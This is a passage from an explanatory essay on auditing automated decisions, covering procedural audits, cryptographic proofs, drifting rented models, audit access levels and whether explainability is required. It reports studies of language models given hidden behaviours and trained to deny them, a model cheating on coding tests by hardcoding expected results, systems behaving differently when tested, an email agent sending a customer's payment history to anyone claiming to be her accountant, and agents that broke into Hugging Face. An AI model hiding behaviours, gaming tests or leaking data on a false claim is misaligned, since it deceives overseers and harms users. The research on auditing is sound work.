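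Suppose the lender's policy requires an analyst to test any new weights for disparities between men and women, and the head of credit to sign the results, before the weights go live. The files show that new weights went live on 3 March, the analyst tested them on 5 March and the head of credit signed the results on 6 March. The auditor can establish from these dates that the lender broke its policy, even if the new weights are excellent, without having to explain any refusal.

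An audit of this kind works only if the organisation has made specific commitments. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urges AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. "We test every version before release" is such a claim, while "we use AI responsibly" is too vague to test. The paper compares developers with aircraft manufacturers, whose passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. It also concedes that some important claims can't be verified.

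Procedural audits rely on documents, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional. An organisation's own audit team can inspect whatever documents exist, but outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. External auditors have more credibility, and European law gives some of them a formal role in checking the documentation and risk management of certain high-risk systems.

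An auditor can miss a bad decision when the files are in good order. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit will produce what the auditor will look for. The lender could test and sign every version on time while using a test too weak to detect anything, such as one with 50 applicants in each group. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats men and women alike should therefore rerun the test as well as check its date.

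### Proving that the lender applied its rule

Even if the lender published its formula, the refused applicant couldn't be sure that the lender had used it in her case. Kroll and colleagues make this point about published rules in general. There can also be reasons to keep a rule secret. Tax authorities don't want evaders to know which details trigger an inspection, and a lender may regard its formula as a trade secret.

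Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that deal with both problems. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender turns its rule into a short string of characters and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the lender can't later pretend it committed to a different rule. The lender keeps an opening key that lets a court check the disclosed rule against the string.

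A commitment alone has a weakness. The lender could destroy the key or seal nonsense in the envelope, and a court would discover only that something was wrong. A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The procedure is as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment A to its rule before any applications arrive.
2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment B to her figures and a commitment C to the decision.
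3. It publishes a proof that the rule in A, applied to the figures in B, gives the decision in C.
4. If she challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to open all three.

Because everyone's proof refers to the same A, the lender also shows that it didn't apply a different rule to people it disliked. For software that makes random choices, Kroll and colleagues suggest generating them all from one recorded number that no interested party controls, so that others can replay the decision.

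The loan formula is simple enough to show the central trick. The lender picks a secret random number r for each weight w and publishes 10w + 7r. Its weights are 2, −3 and 1. If its random numbers are 4, 9 and 6, it publishes

- income: 10 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 48
- debt: 10 × (−3) + 7 × 9 = 33
- years in work: 10 × 1 + 7 × 6 = 52

The applicant multiplies these by her own figures of 5, 2 and 3 and adds the results, which gives 5 × 48 + 2 × 33 + 3 × 52 = 462. The lender tells her that she scored 7 and gives her a single key, 56, which it calculated as 5 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 6. She checks that 10 × 7 + 7 × 56 is also 462. The lender has now shown that its sealed weights give her a score of 7, and she still doesn't know the weights.

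The toy version is easy to cheat, since a score of 14 with a key of 46 also gives 462. Real schemes use arithmetic that makes a second match practically impossible to find. The toy version also reveals her exact score, and a few applicants with different figures could pool their scores and solve for the weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would reveal only that she scored less than 10.

If she really owed 10,000 and a clerk had typed 20,000, she would get 429 instead of 462 and know that something was wrong. She could catch the mistake because she supplied her own figures. In the general procedure, the public sees only a sealed B, and the proof would still pass despite the clerk's mistake. A proof also doesn't make the rule a good one. Kroll and colleagues call their guarantee "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation applied an announced set of rules consistently, and they treat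 whether those rules are justified as a separate problem.

The same tools can prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her gender were reversed. This amounts to a paired test that the lender runs on its own secret model and can't fake. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) develop the idea for rules that stay hidden permanently while others verify their properties and outcomes. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes government records that anyone can audit even though the records and the laws governing them are secret. Its design prevents officials from back-dating entries.

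How much computation a proof takes depends on what the organisation wants to prove. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which applies such methods to secret court proceedings, reports that they run efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary. Proofs about machine learning take more computation. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute produced proofs that an organisation had trained its model as it claimed, but only for logistic regression, a model about as simple as the loan formula. A modern proof can be quick to check, so most of the work falls to the organisation producing it. The lender could probably produce one. The company with the email agent doesn't hold its model's weights, so it would need the provider's help.

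### How audit evidence expires

That dependence on the provider also affects ordinary outcome audits. If the lender keeps its formula unchanged, this year's paired test will still be accurate next year, though the lender's ratio of approval rates may shift as different people apply. A company that rents a language model can't be sure its audit results will stay accurate. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to find out how long the results would hold. The study made 248,400 calls to models.

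In each call, a model read a pitch for a startup and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name and university. The name signalled gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others had attended a less prestigious university in one of the same three countries. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch, or 5,400 calls per model for each pitch.

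The main measure was the premium for an elite education, which is the difference between the average investments in the two groups of founders, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair. Education isn't a protected attribute, and the study needed an effect large enough to track over time. Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route and under the same name for the second round.

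| Model in September 2025 | What became of it | Its premium | Its successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, with a shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

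The preference for elite universities persisted as newer models replaced older ones. It appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches from different industries, and the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Female founders also received more money than male founders in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, though the gap was usually smaller than the one favoring elite universities.

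The size and form of the premium changed between model versions. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement, even though founders from ordinary universities were now much less likely than elite founders to get any money. Mistral's premium more than doubled on the standardised scale but didn't grow in euros. Its successor's investments varied much less, so a similar gap was larger relative to that variation.

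Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts a year apart, using the same dated model name. Its premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an earlier preference for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of nine effects found a change unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the stricter test that allowed for the small number of names, so the study shows that the overall pattern changed but doesn't establish which effects changed.

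Even that conclusion needs some caution. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's moved in a year, and Facchini can't say whether the change was real or noise because each model had only one repeat run. The 2025 records also don't include the name of the model that actually answered. If results can vary this much between runs, a single audit is weak evidence even when it is new.

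The evidence that models were retired doesn't depend on statistics. In New York, an employer can rely on an audit for up to a year, and three of the four models didn't remain available that long. Facchini also read the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months, and no contract guarantees that a model will stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months and gave three, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but a company that looked only at the model's responses wouldn't have noticed.

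Facchini's explanation is that a whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because developers train them on similar data, while the evidence for it comes from one model on one date. When the provider changes that model, the evidence no longer applies, even if the bias remains. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so they illustrate it more than they test it.

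The study recommends auditing successive models as a class, recording which version produced each response, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year. The last two are sensible and fairly cheap. Auditing a class is riskier, because a tendency shared by past models gives reason to expect it in the next one but doesn't guarantee it, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already broken the pattern on some pitches. A company can also avoid the problem by running a model whose weights it holds, so that it decides when the model changes, as the lender does with its formula.

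### Cause and remedy

Suppose the lender accepts that its ratio of 0.70 is a real disparity and wants to correct it. The approval rates don't identify the cause, and each possible cause calls for a different response. The women who applied may have had more debt, the formula may penalise debt more heavily than the risk justifies, or clerks may have mistyped women's figures more often. Kroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a study of online advertising, which showed that changing a user's gender changed which job advertisements appeared but couldn't identify the mechanism.

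An auditor who can switch off parts of a system and rerun it can learn more. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *FunnelAudit* with film and shopping recommenders that draw up a shortlist from nine sources. In one case, the system left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Switching off one source made no difference, nor did switching off three others together, but switching off all four brought the film into the list. The first source had never suggested *Mary Poppins*, but it had been supporting the film's competitors.

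Across 258,809 such cases, testing one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the components that bore some responsibility under this definition. The auditors never had to interpret a model, but they needed control over the whole system. They drew conclusions only about causes and left intent, liability and remedy to whoever had ordered the audit.

An audit of approval rates is least useful to the refused applicant. If the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.70, she still can't tell whether the lender would have approved her if she had been a man. Even if the rates are equal, a clerk could have recorded her debt as twice the actual amount.

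## What explanations and inside access add to an audit

An outcome audit can miss a failure simply because the failure is rare. Suppose an auditor sends the email agent 3,000 test messages, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If it fails on a share p of such messages, the chance of 3,000 correct results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. For n clean queries, the equation is

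(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one message in 1,000, but can't say that it never fails. If it handles 500 messages a day, it could still make a mistake every two days. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean queries.

The bound holds only if the test messages are a random sample of the messages the agent will meet in use. Suppose the agent sends a customer's payment history to anyone who claims to be her accountant, and on average one test message in 10,000 contains that claim. The auditor would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 messages. If fraudsters learn the trick and one real message in 50 contains the claim, the agent will fail on 2% of its messages, twenty times the bound. The bound also stops applying if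 the provider changes the model, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

An auditor can search for failures instead of sampling queries at random. This usually finds more failures, but if the search finds none, the auditor can't use that result to bound the failure rate in ordinary use, because the queries don't represent ordinary use. How much the auditor can conclude from finding nothing depends on how well they can search.

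### The argument for looking inside

Black-box access lets an auditor query a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying can prove a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out without further assumptions.

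With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, and repeat the step until the model fails. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a developer has trained a model to hide, sometimes with only a few examples. Internal activity can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. A model that flatters its users' politics must represent those politics in some way. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the classifier is, because a better one might find what the first one missed.

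"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, which includes documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from the developer's staff. If the documents show that the people who labelled the training data all came from one narrow group, for example, the auditor knows which biases to test for first.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

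Casper and colleagues support their position with a review of other people's experiments, many of them on open models, and don't compare whole audits. In one of their examples, researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods to attack an open model, then trying the results on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign of how powerful white-box methods are, but it also means that an auditor can get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

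### Levels of access

Outside evaluators had gained only a little more access by January 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often had only black-box access, for days instead of weeks. Two organisations got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They propose three levels of access, which combine black-box, grey-box or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model, and they want evaluators to have at least 20 working days at every level.

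*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of whole companies. An auditor at the lowest level takes most of the company's statements on trust, while one at the highest assumes the company may be trying to deceive.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, reasoning traces and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
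| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

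Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Their lists of what each level would miss are judgements, since nobody has run the same audit at all four levels and compared the findings.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face shows how far practice is from these proposals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Even a level 1 audit would normally last longer. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

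The company with the email agent doesn't have the model's weights, but it can give an auditor access to its own logs, instructions and staff. That covers much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

### What one counterfactual can reveal

An auditor can also ask for explanations. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculate how many queries explanations can save when an auditor wants to know whether a secret model is sensitive to a particular input, such as sex. Without explanations, the auditor runs paired tests on that input. If the decision changes in a share ε of all possible pairs, and the auditor accepts a chance δ of missing this, the number of random pairs needed is about

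(1/ε) × ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 pairs, which is the 3/n bound again.

Now suppose the lender answers each query with its decision and a counterfactual explanation, here the nearest application that would get the opposite decision. The loan formula is a linear classifier, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The applications that score exactly 10 form a flat surface, and the shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. The weights give the direction of that path. The refused applicant is 3 points short, so each of her inputs moves by its weight times 3/(2² + 3² + 1²), or 3/14:

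- income: 5 + 2 × 3/14 = 5.43
- debt: 2 − 3 × 3/14 = 1.36
- years in work: 3 + 1 × 3/14 = 3.21

These figures score 10. The changes are 0.43, −0.64 and 0.21, in the same 2 : −3 : 1 ratio as the weights. The counterfactual would also change the input for sex if the formula gave it any weight, so if that input stays the same, its weight is zero. An auditor can therefore learn from one query what would otherwise take thousands.

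The result depends on how the lender measures "nearest". Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance. The measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest favours changing a single input, so it would return the same applicant with 10,000 less debt. That answer leaves sex unchanged whether or not the formula uses it. The applicant would find it more useful, but the auditor would learn much less from it. The auditor also has to know that the model is linear. A lender that regards its formula as a trade secret will not want to reveal its weights in one reply.

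Explanations save auditors fewer queries with other models. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each case, and the natural explanation is the path the case took. In tests on three datasets, auditors who saw these paths needed between 2 and 54 queries on average, compared with 9 to 905 for random pairs. An anchor, another kind of explanation, describes a region of similar cases that get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors give auditors no information beyond the decisions themselves.

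All of these savings assume that the lender tells the truth. Suppose its secret formula penalises women, and it gives the auditor the nearest approved application *from a woman*. The lender's model will approve that application if the auditor submits it, so the explanation seems correct. To expose the lie, the auditor has to find a nearer approved application, which may take many queries. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects false explanations may do better to ignore them and test random pairs.

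A lender could go further and answer all of the auditor's queries with a fairer model than the one it uses on applicants. No number of queries would reveal this. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. The cryptographic commitment with proofs that Kroll and colleagues propose could also tie the answers to one model.

### Where inside access makes a difference

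Goyal and colleagues tested whether inside access can catch a similar trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They then varied how many of the model's layers a probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They did this for three kinds of audit:

- **Substituted answers.** On 1,500 small classifiers, inside access was decisive, and the early layers helped most. This is probably because activity in those layers still resembles the input, so a substituted answer doesn't match the query.
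- **Lies by language models.** On four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, seeing one internal layer mattered a great deal, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly. When the lies were of a kind the probe hadn't met in training, deeper access didn't always help.
- **Gaps between two groups.** On 1,650 small classifiers, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access. The gap is a fact about the outputs, so the inside of the model has little to add.

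This complicates Charnock and colleagues' view that different kinds of access can't replace one another. An auditor comparing approval rates should negotiate for more applications before asking for the model's weights. An auditor who suspects the lender of substituting answers needs inside access or some other proof that the answers are genuine.

The experiments are simpler than real audits. The classifiers in the fairness test had only five inputs, and the researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better method might achieve more with the same access, so their results can't establish how much access any audit requires.

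### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing is harder when nobody knows what the problem is. To test how well auditors can search for one, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 language models in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Two copies learned each behaviour from example conversations, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many copies disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method on one copy of each pair and a stronger method on the other.

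Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and each set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
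| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In each of them, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

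The five white-box tools had mixed results. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The best black-box tool also had uneven results. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because they had learned from raw text and the tool prompted them to continue raw text. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the models.

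Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without improving the audit. They give three reasons:

- The investigator often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.
- Some tools produced false leads. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.
- The investigator missed the meaning of what it found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool revealed internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

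A more capable investigator might do better on all three, so the experiment is better evidence of what Haiku 4.5 could do with inside access than of what such access contains. The white-box tools also had some successes. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. Two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 runs.

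The planted behaviours are artificial, and training a model narrowly to show them can leave traces that make them easier to find than behaviours that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from such games vary with how researchers trained the models, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to natural behaviour. Some of the planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other 6, the tool may not be at fault. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all 7 that passed.

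Tests with human auditors provide better evidence for the value of inside access. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't separate the value of white-box access from that of outside-the-box access.

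Inside access also allows tests that querying can't. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. When the researchers suppressed the internal features they had linked to an objective, the model stopped expressing it. This is evidence that those features helped cause the behaviour, although the objectives were unusually distinctive.

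### How far querying can go

*Pando* (2026) trained 720 language models to make decisions by following small decision trees. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, an auditor who only questioned them did at least as well as one with white-box tools. But a real auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are faithful.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used a much stronger auditor, GPT-6 Astra. They trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes, and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies. The flaw either understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. Astra could only request predictions, and its instructions didn't mention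 planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

For two of the clean models, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights. Its descriptions of those models hardly improved, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, up from 94.7% without the weights.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A hospital would have to check every report before acting on it. Liu and Yang's own script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing which kinds to look for.

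These models had only 25 inputs, and a program could query them easily. The flaws were also fairly common. Each understated subgroup contained 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 50 would very probably include at least one member. It would be harder to find the flaw in an email agent that misbehaves only when a message contains a particular phrase, because the auditor could send millions of messages without ever using the phrase.

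### Matching evidence to questions

The table sorts the main audit questions by the evidence that can settle them.

| Audit question | Main evidence | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did the email agent send, and did someone approve it first? | Record | A protected log with the recipient, time, text and approval |
| Did the lender test its new weights before using them? | Record | Dated test results and sign-offs |
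| Do men and women get loans at different rates? | Outcomes | Enough real decisions, with each applicant's sex |
| Does an applicant's sex itself change the decision? | Outcomes or explanation | Paired applications, or one truthful nearest counterfactual if the model is linear |
| Does the agent fail on more than one ordinary message in 1,000? | Outcomes | About 3,000 clean results on messages drawn at random from real use |
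| Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | Explanation and record | An explanation the auditor can check by running the model, and the figures the lender used |
| Do the lender's answers come from the model it really uses? | Record or model internals | A commitment with proofs, a trusted third party that holds the model, or inside access |
| Which part of a model produces a behaviour? | Model internals | Permission to change the internal activity and observe the effect |
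| Does a language model have a harmful behaviour that almost nothing triggers? | No evidence yet settles this | Targeted queries, training data and model internals all help the search, but finding nothing isn't proof |

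## Whether a system must be explainable to be used responsibly

The last of the four conditionals says that nobody can use a system responsibly without explanation or audit. Since some audits need no explanation, the case for requiring explanations has to stand on its own. It usually rests on three premises:

1. An organisation uses a system responsibly only if it can justify the system's decisions.
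2. It can justify a decision only if it can explain the decision.
3. It can explain a decision only if a person can follow how the system works.

If all three are true, an organisation can responsibly use only interpretable systems. The lender could keep its formula, but the company would have to switch off its email agent.

Few people dispute that decisions need a justification, but explaining a decision doesn't require a readable model. A lender can give an applicant a true counterfactual explanation of a network's decision, which tells her what change to her application would have changed the result. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) also reject the requirement in *What is Interpretability?*, but for a different reason. On one standard philosophical account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and some particular facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball moved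 by deducing it from the law that magnets attract steel and the fact that someone brought a magnet near the ball. A deduction with a million steps is as valid as one with three, so Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but never makes a network unexplainable. That is a consistent way to use the word, but the counterfactual is the better objection because an applicant can use it, whereas she can do nothing with a million multiplications.

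Most of the dispute is therefore about whether justifying a decision requires explaining it.

### Drugs that work by unknown mechanisms

Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, even after decades of use. A doctor can still justify recommending it, because trials have shown that it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this example in *Justifiability and AI* to argue that people can trust something without understanding it. Following the philosopher Alex John London, they attribute the trust mainly to the institutions that test and approve drugs. People wouldn't trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator didn't care about patients' safety.

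Doctors could also explain some treatments that turned out to be mistaken. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that a larger operation made the cancer less likely to return than a smaller one. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

The analogy has a weakness, which is that the population in a drug trial is fairly stable. Human bodies change slowly, so a trial stays informative for years, but a lender's applicants can change within months. Suppose a network decides wrongly for 5% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones. If 2% of the applicants in the lender's test were self-employed, the measured error rate was

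0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%.

The lender then advertises to delivery drivers, and the self-employed share rises to 30%. The error rate becomes

0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 40% = 15.5%,

although the network is the same and the test was accurate.

Doctors have a similar problem when they prescribe a drug to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial. They watch for side effects instead of waiting for someone to discover the mechanism. The lender could likewise track errors for each type of applicant, but it would find the problem only after making the mistakes. It would also have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, to learn whether they would repay.

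Rich Caruana and colleagues described models, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. In the records, fewer patients with asthma had died because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose that 5% of these patients die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that predicts 5% is accurate. But if a hospital uses the model to decide who can safely go home, patients with asthma lose the care that made the prediction accurate, and 20% die. Checking the predictions against past records wouldn't reveal the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records had received intensive care.

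A doctor who could read the model might well notice its odd treatment of asthma. A tester could also find it without reading the model, by changing "asthma" from no to yes and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if they thought to check asthma. Caruana's team preferred a readable model in which they could correct the effect, even though a neural network was more accurate.

The hospital could also run a trial comparing patients whose doctors see the predictions with patients whose doctors don't. This is closer to the evidence that justifies a drug. An organisation that relies on the drug analogy should therefore have tested what happens when people act on its model's outputs, because a good score on old data doesn't show that.

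### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical systems using reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. On this view, someone can know the time from a good clock without knowing how clocks work. They call their version for software computational reliabilism. Their evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, checks that its results are robust, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

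A system that is reliable for some cases may be much less reliable for others. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives the example of a system that is right for 90% of people overall, but for 97% of group A and only 65% of group B. A doctor with a patient from group B should trust the system much less than its overall record suggests. Accuracy may also vary within group B, and every patient belongs to many groups. The system's reliability therefore supports a prediction about one patient only to the extent that someone has tested the system on people like her.

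Even a well-founded prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma accept this, and Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcome the concession in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* but still see reasons for fear. Babic and colleagues give the example of a neural network, built by researchers at Stanford, that predicts whether a patient will die in the next 3 to 12 months. A doctor may have good grounds for believing the prediction and still not know whether to tell the patient, and an explanation of how the network made the prediction wouldn't settle that either.

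### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues want organisations to justify automated decisions instead of trying to explain them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test his blood. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

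Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to reveal a model's motivating reasons but can't, and that people can supply normative reasons without examining the model's inner workings. They compare this with a US appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and doesn't try to find out what really moved the judge, which even the judge may not know.

The comparison helps their case less than they suggest. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals court, so the court cares about some of the causes of a decision. The trial judge also writes the opinion that the court reviews, whereas someone other than the network has to justify its decision. That person may find a good reason that wasn't the system's actual reason. For example, they could find a sound justification for sending someone a payment history when the email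 agent sent it only because the request was firm.

Babic and colleagues' own examples show that a justification can depend on causes. In one, Tom is waiting for a kidney and is 57th in a queue of 100. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 to Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but they consider whether it would be acceptable if chance had produced it. A fair lottery would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so a hospital that offered this defence would need very strong evidence that a lottery had caused the order.

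In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say the policy may still be sound if the white patients are sicker, but not if the hospital fails to recognise illness in Black patients. The table gives invented figures for two hospitals that each see 100 white and 100 Black patients.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
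|---|---|---|
| White patients who need treatment | 90 | 90 |
| White patients who get it | 90 | 90 |
| Black patients who need treatment | 60 | 90 |
| Black patients who get it | 60 | 60 |
| Black patients who need it and don't get it | 0 | 30 |

Both hospitals refuse 10 white patients and 40 Black patients, but only Hospital 1 can justify its refusals. To tell the hospitals apart, an investigator has to find out which patients were really ill, perhaps from later laboratory tests, but she doesn't need to know how either hospital's model works. To justify its decisions, then, a hospital may have to explain why a pattern of refusals arose, but it doesn't have to explain how the model calculated each one.

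### Human decision-makers as black boxes

People can't fully explain their own decisions, and organisations employ them anyway. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, and argued that regulators may be demanding more transparency from machines than anyone gets from people. In their view, an algorithm should offer the kind of reasons people give one another, not an account of its internal workings. Erasmus and colleagues list Zerilli and London among the writers who think opaque models pose no special problem because human decision-makers raise similar issues.

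A loan officer who refuses an applicant might cite the applicant's debt when the applicant's accent is what influenced the decision. No bank would insist on an account of the officer's brain activity before letting the officer work. So if a bank may rely on loan officers, the fact that nobody can trace a network's calculations isn't enough to rule it out.

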